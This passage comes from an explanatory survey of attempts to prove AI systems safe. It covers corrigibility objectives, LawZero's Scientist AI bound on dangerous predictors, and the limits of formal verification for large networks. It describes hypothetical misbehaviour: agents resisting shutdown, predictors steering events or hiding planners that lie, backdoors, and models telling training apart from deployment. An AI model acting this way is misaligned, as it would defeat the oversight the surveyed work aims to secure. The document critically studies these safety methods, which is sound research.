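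Neither paper proves that gradient descent reaches an equilibrium. Two networks that keep adapting to each other can cycle through the same strategies without settling, like rock-paper-scissors players who always respond to the opponent's last move. The proof for the newer protocol shows that a fairly small honest B exists by constructing it with a version of gradient descent that needs the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that this procedure "cannot be run", because finding those answers takes exponential computing power. Real training would have to find B some other way. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops related protocols with a single prover, which removes the contest between two models.

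### Corrigible agents

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist, since it can't achieve them once it is off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
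3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

Nayebi proves that in a one-step game, every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and only then pursues its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these five objectives, with weights far enough apart that lower objectives can't outweigh higher ones. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, in that order, and task scores run from −1 to 1. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 14. The agent could gain at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 on truthfulness, reversibility and the task, so it waits.

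Much of this follows directly from giving the desired behaviour the highest reward, so the result depends on how well the objectives capture what people want. For instance, the definition of truthfulness gives the highest possible score to an agent that says nothing.

Another theorem allows several rounds, learned objectives and imperfect planning. It bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. But its conditions hold only if the discount factor γ, the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now, is below 1/9. Reinforcement learning often uses values near 0.99. Spacing the weights further apart doesn't remove this limit, because the condition compares the smallest safety margin with the sum of all the weights, which is always more than four times as large. The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds.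 At γ = 0.1, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error by about a billion.

For a deep network, the proof still lacks a bound on that error. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which a developer could estimate on test data, but the theorem needs a limit on the error in every possible history. Nayebi seems too optimistic in describing the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the five objectives accurately, because an agent that optimises learned scores will tend to seek out the histories where those scores are wrong. The theorem also assumes that the agent comes close to maximising the weighted sum, and training a network on a reward doesn't prove that the network pursues that reward.

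## Can training be proved unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor?

Theorems about idealised agents describe how a system with certain beliefs and goals would behave, but they don't show that training would produce that system, and it might instead produce one with goals that nobody chose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers all the predictors that a training process might return and bounds the probability of getting a dangerous one. It is the most direct attempt so far to prove a general-purpose training process safe. The bound is the product of two numbers, and nobody has measured either of them.

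The proposed system is called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build a safer kind of AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The project starts from a worry about how developers train language models. Imitating human text may teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for how its answers affect the people who judge them. Bengio and colleagues call the possible result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified.

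### From the 2025 proposal to a theorem

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI as a safer path than building ever more capable agents. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, breaks agency into three parts: ways of acting on the world, goal-directedness and intelligence. The plan is to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

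The 2025 argument that the system would lack goals relied on a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the world. Such an objective never rewards the system for steering events, but training could still accidentally produce a predictor that steers them. In a talk that November, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that this is very unlikely because agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors. The 2026 paper turns this argument into a bound.

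### Claims and facts

The predictor Q takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability Q(y | x) that y is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, Q returns 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

Before training, a process called contextualisation sorts the data into facts and claims. Direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven theorems count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that someone made a claim. For instance, the assertion that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a record that this claim appeared in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ in 2025. In his post introducing LawZero, Bengio compares the predictor to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

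A predictor trained only on such records might still learn nothing except what people tend to say. The design therefore requires the predictor, whenever a source claims X during training, to estimate the probability that X is true and use that estimate to help explain why the source made the claim. A second learned component, the explainer, proposes other statements that might help explain it. A single fact about a chemical compound can explain thousands of claims by different authors in different languages, so a predictor biased toward simple explanations should come to rely on facts.

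Bengio and colleagues list this last step as an assumption and suggest ways to test it. Evidence from elsewhere is thin. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tests the related idea that language models favour truth because it compresses better. It reports an effect at 86 million weights on two datasets and none in smaller models. The paper also withdraws several of its earlier claims and treats compression as only one interpretation of the remaining results.

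The target of training is a Bayesian posterior, Pₙ. It starts from a prior over all causal models of the world that a program can express, with more weight on shorter programs, and updates those weights using the n records in the data. Like the ideal Bayesian agents in earlier theorems, it can't be computed. Training lowers a loss, J(Q), which is zero only if the predictor Q agrees with Pₙ on every question. The paper states the conditions J must satisfy but doesn't supply a finished objective.

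Here, "honest" means only that a predictor's answers depend on the prior, the data and the limits of its computation, and not on the effects those answers will have, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that the approach only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. That may understate what is needed, since the 2026 design also rules out starting from an existing language model.

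### The guardrail

A separate program screens each answer before release. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability p of a harmful event H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a threshold α or more, the program withholds it.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, and estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm from −4.6 to −0.8, and any sensible threshold would block the answer.

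The guardrail gets its estimates of harm from the predictor it is guarding, so it fails if the predictor underestimates harm in the cases the guardrail should block. The theorem is about this failure.

### No reward for consequences

Accuracy alone isn't a safe goal for a predictor whose answers influence the world, because it can make its own forecasts come true. A footballer who has bet on his team to lose can do the same by playing badly, and LawZero uses a similar example. The design requires that the objective, the update rule and the choice between saved versions of the model never depend on what happens, or would happen, when someone uses the answers. Picking the version that made the fewest errors after release would break this rule, because a model can reduce its errors by steering the world.

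The predictor may still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. If developers later observe those consequences, they may add them as ordinary records to the data for a new training run.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a random walk. A whole number z goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance that it goes up equals whatever probability the predictor gives, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every prediction in that range is therefore correct. A predictor can steer z toward 5 by predicting 75% whenever z is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. Its forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, so no measure of calibration could distinguish it from a predictor that always predicts 50%.

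Symmetry can. If one swaps left and right in every future coin toss and every announcement, the prior considers the mirrored future exactly as likely as the original. A consequence-invariant predictor has to give mirrored answers to mirrored questions. Write b(z) for the announced chance of a step to the right at z, minus one half. The condition is then

> b(−z) = −b(z)

The predictor that steers towards 5 has b(3) = 0.25 because 3 is below 5, so the condition requires b(−3) = −0.25. But −3 is also below 5, so b(−3) is actually 0.25. Therefore, no consequence-invariant predictor can pull the number towards 5 from every value.

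It can, however, pull the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. It can also pull positive numbers towards 5 and negative ones towards −5. Bengio and colleagues mention the case of 0. They also note that the protection depends on how many equally likely counterparts an event has, a broader limitation that they call critical but don't analyse. It is unclear what the counterpart would be for a real harm, such as an AI system escaping human control.

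In general, let σ be any relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for all such σ,

> Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

The posterior Pₙ always has this property, because the relabelling changes neither the prior nor the data. A trained network generally won't, because its errors are already lopsided at its random starting weights. The paper therefore places the requirement on the training process, which must be as likely to turn one predictor into another as it is to turn the relabelled version of the first into the relabelled version of the second.

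Such a process can still return a predictor that steers towards 5, as long as it is equally likely to return one that steers towards −5 when it starts from mirrored weights. Consequence-invariance removes a systematic preference from training, and the theorem is meant to deal with predictors that still steer by accident.

### The bound

The theorem measures danger by the guarded system's total effect on H, which is the log-odds of H if people use the guarded predictor minus the log-odds if the system withholds every answer. A predictor is dangerous if this difference exceeds A_safe, a limit the designers choose. Both log-odds are computed from Pₙ, so danger is defined relative to the ideal posterior.

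Next, divide all predictors into narrow bands with nearly equal loss. The bound uses two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are still random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The theorem states that at every training step t,

> Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

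The proof takes two lines. The probability of a dangerous predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the chance of being in the band times the chance of being dangerous given that band:

> Pr(dangerous) = Σ Pr(band B) · Pr(dangerous | B)
>
> ≤ Σ Pr(band B) · C_bad · R_shell = C_bad · R_shell

The inequality follows from the definitions of the two numbers, and the last step holds because the chances of being in each band add up to 1. If at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies this fraction by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

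The safety guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once one assumes that C_bad exists. That requirement is very weak, because the paper also assumes that training can't reach predictors that were impossible at the start. With finitely many bands, one can then always set C_bad to 1 divided by the smallest non-zero starting fraction. With this choice, the theorem holds even for a process designed to reward harm, but the bound is at least 1 and so rules nothing out.

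The proof doesn't use honesty, contextualisation or consequence-invariance, which matter only as reasons to expect C_bad and R_shell to be small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, one of which is that C_bad and R_shell are small. It adds that the case is not an absolute guarantee.

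A simpler result in the paper's appendix doesn't need C_bad or R_shell. If training brings Q ever closer to Pₙ, and a guarded Pₙ would be safe, then the guarded predictor is safe in the limit. This result shows most clearly how accuracy and safety support each other in this design. But it applies only in the limit and gives no rate of convergence, whereas the main theorem covers every step of training.

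### Ten thousand errors and one cause

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Here H is severe psychological harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. Suppose the chatbot has to get 100 harmful replies past the guardrail for each user. The predictor must then underestimate the risk 10,000 times. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

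> 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The figure holds only if the errors are independent, but the same weights produce all of a network's answers. Suppose a predictor answers ordinary questions well but has never learned to use the part of a question that specifies whether the reply goes out. It gives the same estimate of harm whether or not the reply goes out, so the difference is always zero, the guardrail lets every reply through, and this one flaw causes all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million has this flaw, and the unguarded chatbot would be dangerous, R_shell is at least one in a million, however many errors the harm requires.

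Trained networks can make errors on many inputs at once. Vardi and colleagues proved, for simple networks and certain datasets, that a single small perturbation changes the network's answer on every training example.

The paper addresses part of this objection. It states that the 0.01 figure is only illustrative, that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and that R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors with the whole pattern of errors, whatever causes them. These points defend the theorem but don't provide a number to replace 10^−20,000.

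A more substantial reply is that the objective has to give questions about harm a minimum share of the weight, so a predictor that gets them all wrong has a higher loss and belongs to a different band. The paper argues that, within a band, errors that happen to support one harmful plan should be a tiny share of all the errors that add the same amount to the loss.

This helps less than it seems to, because R_shell is the maximum over all bands, including the higher ones that training passes through. Moving a flawed predictor to another band therefore doesn't remove it from the bound. The flaw may also cause little error on the questions that J checks. In most conversations, releasing a reply barely changes the chance of harm, so a predictor that ignores this effect is nearly right on most of those questions.

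An appendix replaces the coin-flip arithmetic with geometry. It represents the predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each question. In the simplest case, the loss fixes the arrow's length and all directions are equally likely. If m of the dimensions concern the harm, they account for m/d of the squared length on average, and a much larger share is very improbable when d is large. For d = 1,000,000 and m = 10,000, the average share is 1%, and the chance of reaching 2% is below 10^−850 by the appendix's formula.

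The result again depends on how freely the errors can vary. If errors on related questions are correlated, so that only 100 directions are independent and one of them concerns the harm, the average share is still 1%, but the formula now guarantees only that the chance of the share reaching 2% is below 82%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their exponent can shrink sharply in a similar way if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss.

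### Does training favour dangerous predictors?

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because nothing in the objective favours dangerous predictors. Training would produce one only through accidental correlations with things that do affect the optimiser, such as gradients or the curvature of the loss.

But the lack of a direct reward is fairly weak evidence. For example, gradient flow can converge to fragile classifiers even though nothing in the objective rewards fragility. The theorems about this don't show how common fragile networks are among random networks with the same loss, so they don't directly measure anything like C_bad.

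The appendix also gives a less optimistic picture than the main text. It bounds C_bad by e^K, where K measures how well the features visible to the optimiser could identify dangerous predictors within a band. According to the paper, K is probably of the same order as m, the number of errors that have to coincide. If K equals m in the chatbot example, C_bad could be as large as e^10,000, or about 10^4,343. A factor of that size makes little difference when multiplied by 10^−20,000, but it makes the bound useless if R_shell is one in a million, so the bound helps only if dangerous predictors are rare enough to begin with.

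A predictor might also contain a hidden planner that gives honest answers except where a lie would help it. The paper argues that such a planner would have to either show up in the explainer's stated reasons, where people could find it, or produce a pattern of wrong probabilities that J penalises. Inspecting those reasons could miss beliefs that the network can't put into words. Researchers call the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge", and Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves it.

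### What the theorem leaves out

The bound concerns one risk, that the predictor itself turns out to have harmful goals or to behave as if it had. The paper excludes the following:

- **Honest mistakes.** A predictor may cause harm because it lacks data or computing power. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, even Pₙ will rate it as unlikely, and the theorem uses Pₙ to define danger.
- **Misuse.** People may use an honest predictor for harmful ends, or attack it with specially designed questions.
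- **Agents built on top of the predictor.** The theorem also doesn't cover several predictors that interact.
- **A manipulated target.** Someone could choose the prior or the data so that the posterior itself leads to harm.
- **A finished contextualisation algorithm.** The paper lists what the process must achieve and leaves the algorithm to later work.

The designers must also specify H, which is a hard problem for any general-purpose system.

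Bengio and colleagues also assume separately that a guarded Pₙ stays within A_safe over the whole period of use. They need this assumption because the guardrail checks one answer at a time, while the risk of harm can accumulate across answers. If each of 1,000 released answers raises the log-odds of H by just under 0.01, and the increases add up, the total is nearly 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000. If the assumption fails, the perfectly honest predictor counts as dangerous, as do most predictors close to it, and R_shell is near 1.

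### Why experiments could refute the bound but not establish it

Researchers could train many predictors, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many within one narrow band of loss would cast doubt on a claim that R_shell and C_bad are both small. Bengio and colleagues propose tests of this kind and suggest checking whether gradients or curvature predict some measurable stand-in for danger among predictors with equal loss. If they do, C_bad may be large.

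Failing to find a dangerous predictor proves much less. If researchers trained a thousand predictors independently and none was dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that training produces a dangerous one less than about 0.3% of the time. No feasible number of runs could confirm a probability like 10^−850. Even the 0.3% figure assumes that researchers can recognise a dangerous predictor. They may not be able to, because the definition relies on Pₙ, which nobody can compute, and a predictor may fail only in conversations that the testers never try.

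R_shell is even harder to estimate, because it describes random networks at each level of loss. A network with random weights has practically no chance of predicting as well as a trained one, so sampling random networks would almost never reach the low-loss bands. Bengio and colleagues point to methods from statistical physics for estimating how many states a system has at each energy level. These methods could provide useful probes, but Bengio and colleagues say that probes can't certify a small R_shell without a structural argument or samples that demonstrably represent the whole band.

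LawZero has apparently not yet published an experiment with a trained Scientist AI. In November 2026, Be Giant described the system as still under construction. LawZero's *Research* page includes an experiment on a related risk, that a network might behave differently once training is over. In it, language models with 8 to 32 billion weights could easily detect when the researchers had disturbed their internal activations. The models could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell dropout, a random masking that developers use in training, from the noise that developers sometimes add when a model is in use. These were ordinary language models, so the result is not evidence about R_shell, but it does make it less safe to assume that a network cannot tell whether it is in training.

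### Predictors inside agents

Published criticism has mostly addressed the idea of Scientist AI rather than the 2026 bound. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a reply to an earlier bound on harm and to the 2025 proposal, focuses on the program around the predictor. It quotes the proposal's admission that the system "can easily be given goal-directedness through deployment scaffolding", and argues that people, rather than any property of the predictor, have to enforce the commitment to avoid such scaffolding.

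The 2026 paper accepts the premise and puts any agency into separate code whose goals people can read and audit, with the predictor checking each action. Those goals are probably easier to inspect than goals hidden in weights. But the theorem then covers only the predictor, and LawZero is already working on agents built around it.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* suggests that honest answers could be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe steps that include building an agent to do it. The predictor in the 2026 design only assigns probabilities to statements, so it wouldn't produce such a plan on its own. But a person or program could propose many plans and keep the one to which the predictor assigned the highest probability of success. Nothing in the predictor's training would prevent this. The guardrail might, depending on how the designers had defined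 H and how well the predictor predicted the harm.

The same post argues that an agent that seeks out information tends to learn more than a system that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues let the surrounding code run searches and use tools for the predictor, as long as the results enter only as evidence. Training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the incentive to steer, and their argument would no longer apply. A developer under competitive pressure might find that kind of training attractive for the reason the post gives.

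## Why do the proofs get harder as networks grow?

The Scientist AI bound depends on the share of predictors that are dangerous, which nobody can measure. A more direct approach would be to train one network and then prove that it is safe, as verifiers already do for small classifiers and controllers. This is harder for large networks because there are too many cases to check, the faster methods give loose bounds, attention layers can magnify changes in their input without limit, and nobody knows what structure in the weights would make a short proof possible.

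### Too many cases

A ReLU unit is linear as long as its input stays on one side of zero. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) calls a unit stable if its computed bounds show that its input stays on one side for every permitted network input, and unstable otherwise. An exact verifier may have to consider two cases for each unstable unit. With 30 unstable units there are up to about a billion combinations, and with 300 there are up to about 10⁹⁰.

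In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Brau and colleagues explain that it is equivalent to deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. To turn a formula into a network, write true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "a or b or not c" then becomes

> 1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

The term for the clause "a or b or not c" is 0 when a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise. Adding up one such term for each clause in a formula gives a network whose output reaches the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies them all. Further units detect inputs other than 0 and 1, which the specification excludes. A verifier that proves the output always stays below the number of clauses has proved that no assignment satisfies the formula. If it could do this quickly for every network, it could also solve every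 problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included 100 random formulas encoded in a similar way, with up to 100 variables. Four of the thirteen tools solved all of them. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) explains that verifiers rarely check every combination, because their bounds can rule out groups of cases at once.

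A standard test, ACAS Xu, consists of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 hidden units. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. Its results on four of the competition's benchmarks were:

| Networks | Weights | Questions | Proved | Disproved |
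|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the questions about VGG-16 let only a single pixel change, which probably leaves most of its units stable. The rows also aren't directly comparable, because the two middle benchmarks exclude images that a simple method could already verify, and the transformer benchmark also excludes images on which an attack succeeded.

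A fairer test of size compares networks trained the same way for the same task. Konstantin Kaulen, who helped organise the competition, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, 6.6% of the checks on the standard network ran out of time, compared with 14.3% on a wider version. At ε = 8/255, both figures were about 1.3%. Training for larger perturbations pushes a network harder towards weights that are easy to bound, which may explain why width made little difference at ε = 8/255.

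Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard tools must fit the necessary matrices on a single accelerator, and they adapt the tools to spread the work over several. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, speed up the calculation by working out in advance everything that depends only on the architecture. Their software ran a precise method called DeepPoly on a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million units. The largest network that any competing DeepPoly tool finished had fewer than one million. However, the bounds the software produces may still be too loose to prove anything. VGG-16 is also small compared with language models such as GPT-3, from 2020, which has about 1,300 times as many weights.

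### Bounds that are too loose

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. Their proofs are still valid, but the verifiers can fail to prove a property that is true. Interval bounds lose precision because they don't account for how units depend on each other. Better methods keep track of some of these dependencies, but most still approximate each ReLU separately, which limits how tight their bounds can be.

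Suppose a network adds two units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. The largest possible output is 2. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately at 2, so it gives an upper bound of 4.

A more precise method encloses the graph of each ReLU in a convex region, because optimisation over convex regions is fast. Each unit's input z here lies between −2 and 2. The smallest convex region containing the graph over that range is a triangle, whose top edge is z/2 + 1. At z = 0, it allows an output of 1, although the true output is 0. Adding the top edges of the two units gives

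> (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The bound has improved from 4 to 3, but no method that encloses the two units separately can improve it further. Shmuel and Katz call this general limit the convex relaxation barrier.

The fastest tools use only two straight lines per unit. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how α-CROWN, part of α,β-CROWN, tunes the lower line. Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the tool uses gradient descent to find the slopes that give the tightest final bound. Tuning makes no difference in the example because all the looseness comes from the upper lines.

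There are two ways past the barrier. One is to bound the units together. For all permitted inputs,

> ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ + 1

so the output is at most 2, which is exact. The other is to split cases. Depending on which units are active, the output equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0, and none of these exceeds 2.

Splitting and joint bounds both take a lot of computation. Each unit that is split can double the work. Joint bounds avoid some splitting, but a layer of 200 units contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Shmuel and Katz therefore compute joint bounds for only a few units, which they choose using the rules that determine where a verifier splits. On networks that classify handwritten digits, their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries than the original and took 17% less time.

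The competition shows how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, tries an attack and then α-CROWN's bounds, and never splits. It proved 54 of the ACAS Xu properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

Loose bounds in one layer also loosen the bounds in later layers. Suppose the next layer contains ReLU(s − 2.5), where s is the sum of the two units. Since s never exceeds 2, this unit always outputs 0. But a verifier that knows only that s is at most 3 has to treat the unit as unstable and enclose it in another triangle, which adds more slack for the layer after that. According to Das and colleagues, this loss of precision compounds across layers and often leaves the final bounds too loose to settle whether the property holds. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that the advantage of their tighter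 bounds for transformers increased with depth, as one would expect if errors compound.

The difficulty of a proof depends partly on how the weights represent a function, not just on the function itself. Another benchmark in the competition uses a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network to have more unstable units without changing its outputs. This makes a property harder to prove without changing whether it is true. Certified training does the opposite by finding weights that make the network's outputs easy to bound, but the resulting network is less accurate.

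### Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

A network with a small, known Lipschitz constant needs neither case splitting nor layer-by-layer bounds. Standard transformers can't use this solution because attention scores each pair of tokens by multiplying them together (a dot product), so the tokens determine both the attention weights and the values that the layer averages.

In the simplest case, each token is a single number. For the sequence q, s, −s, the layer's output at the first position is

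> (q·e^(q²) + s·e^(qs) − s·e^(−qs)) / (e^(q²) + e^(qs) + e^(−qs))

At q = 0 the three weights are equal and the output is 0. Raising q to 0.001 shifts the weights slightly towards s. With s = 10, the output moves to about 0.067, which is 67 times the change in q. With s = 100, it moves to about 6.7, or 6,700 times the change. This ratio grows with the square of s, and nothing in the architecture limits s, so no finite constant bounds the ratio for all inputs.

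If the tokens can't exceed some size, a finite constant exists, but it may be very large. Transformers rescale their tokens to a standard size in a step called layer normalisation. Brau and colleagues point out that this step has the same problem, because it divides by the spread of a token's entries and so magnifies changes without limit as that spread approaches zero.

Several replacements for the standard attention layer exist, and each changes what the layer can do. One scores a pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between their vectors instead of their dot product. This makes the layer Lipschitz, but the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. Another rescales the scores during training. LipsFormer replaces every component of the transformer and scores tokens by the angle between their vectors, ignoring the vectors' lengths.

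Attention scores based on angles stay within a fixed range, which limits the gap between them. As with the transformer that detects a symbol in a string, no fixed gap can keep attention on one relevant token in texts of every length. A standard transformer can overcome this by increasing its scores, but its Lipschitz constant is infinite because those scores can grow without limit.

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these designs more useful for stabilizing training. LipNeXt, which has two billion weights, moves information between positions with fixed shifts instead of attention.

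Verifiers can still bound attention near one input, where the tokens can't vary much. This is hard even for the small vision transformers in the competition, which have two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and classify only around 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation. The winning tool proved robustness at ε = 1/255 for 123 of 200 images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The team that proposed the vision transformer benchmark, which also develops α,β-CROWN, warns that the benchmark may not expose incorrect proofs.

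*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts something similar for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It tests whether small changes to the numbers that encode a text can change the model's next token. The calculation includes a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of 50 texts for changes within a radius of 0.002, but some of the certificates were wrong. Raising the factor to 2 removed all the errors found in testing and reduced the certified share to 40%. Because the factor was chosen by testing, the results are useful evidence about GPT-2 but not proofs.

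### Short proofs need structure

The proof that a ReLU network with non-negative weights is monotone takes a few lines and covers infinitely many inputs, because the designer built in the structure that the proof relies on. A trained transformer may also contain structure that would support a short proof, but someone has to find it first.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. The researchers trained very small transformers, with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of several numbers. In the main setting, the input was four numbers from 0 to 63, and they aimed to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

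The most obvious proof is to run the model on every input. There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can do this easily, and the result is exact. This proof requires no understanding of the model.

A shorter proof can use the structure of the model's weights. The attention head gives larger numbers higher scores, then copies whatever it attends to into the output. If the largest number always gets enough attention, the model answers correctly. The proof can therefore check each combination of the largest number, the next-largest number and the number in the last position, and assume the worst case for the rest. That leaves at most 64³ combinations (about 262,000) to check, instead of 64⁴ inputs.

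Even shorter proofs replace the weight matrices with simple patterns, such as "the score rises steadily with the number", and bound the difference between the pattern and the actual weights. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to models trained from 151 random starting points. Writing shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and for a given proof length, a more accurate account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound. But the shortest proofs gave much weaker bounds than the longer proofs.

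The researchers identify "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. The weights never match the simple pattern exactly, and the remainder looks like noise. In practice, most of this noise cancels out, but a proof can't assume this. It has to allow for the worst case in each matrix, and these allowances multiply when the network multiplies the matrices. A proof could calculate the noise exactly instead, but it would no longer be short.

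This happened in a model with one layer, a known task and a complete explanation of how it works. For a language model with 100,000 possible tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens, the number of inputs is

> 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

Reducing the exponent by one, as in the proof for four numbers, would still leave 10^4,995 cases. The length of a proof for such a model would have to barely grow with the number of inputs, which would require an explanation of nearly everything the model does that affects the property. Nobody has such an explanation for a large language model.

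### Arguments that presume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, proposes relaxing the standard of proof. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Their heuristic arguments estimate a quantity from a system's structure, treating parts of the system as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection between them. If someone finds a connection later, the estimate changes, whereas a valid proof never needs such a revision.

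This approach handles structureless noise much better. Suppose 10,000 errors, each between −0.01 and 0.01, add up in a network's output. A proof that uses only these bounds has to allow for a total of 100. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over that range, their total is typically about 0.6 in either direction. A margin of 5 would be ample under that assumption but far too small for the proof to succeed.

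ARC hopes to use such estimates for failures that are too rare to find by sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested early methods for estimating how often transformers with one, two and four layers would produce a particular unlikely token. The true probabilities ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. The methods closest to a heuristic argument fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated from it. They did better than plain sampling, but worse than a form of guided testing that searched for inputs likely to produce the token.

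AlgZoo, a challenge ARC published in January 2026, shows how early this research still is. It includes small recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers could explain versions with 10 and 32 weights, but not one with 432. They asked for a method that could estimate that network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

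The estimates may also be wrong where safety matters most. A single flaw can cause thousands of errors at once, as in the Scientist AI chatbot example, and a heuristic argument would account for these errors only if it included that flaw. Training could also produce connections that are hard to notice, for instance because an attacker has planted a backdoor. An estimate that leaves out these connections may still be the best available, but it doesn't give an upper bound on the risk.

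### What AI-written mathematics changes

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, often in a form that a computer can check. This raises the question of whether they could also prove that a large network is safe.

AI systems can reduce the work of building verification tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did almost all the work on Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 verification competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used the agent to build it in two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which researchers have developed over many years. The organisers judged none of Vibecheck's answers wrong, compared with one of α,β-CROWN's.

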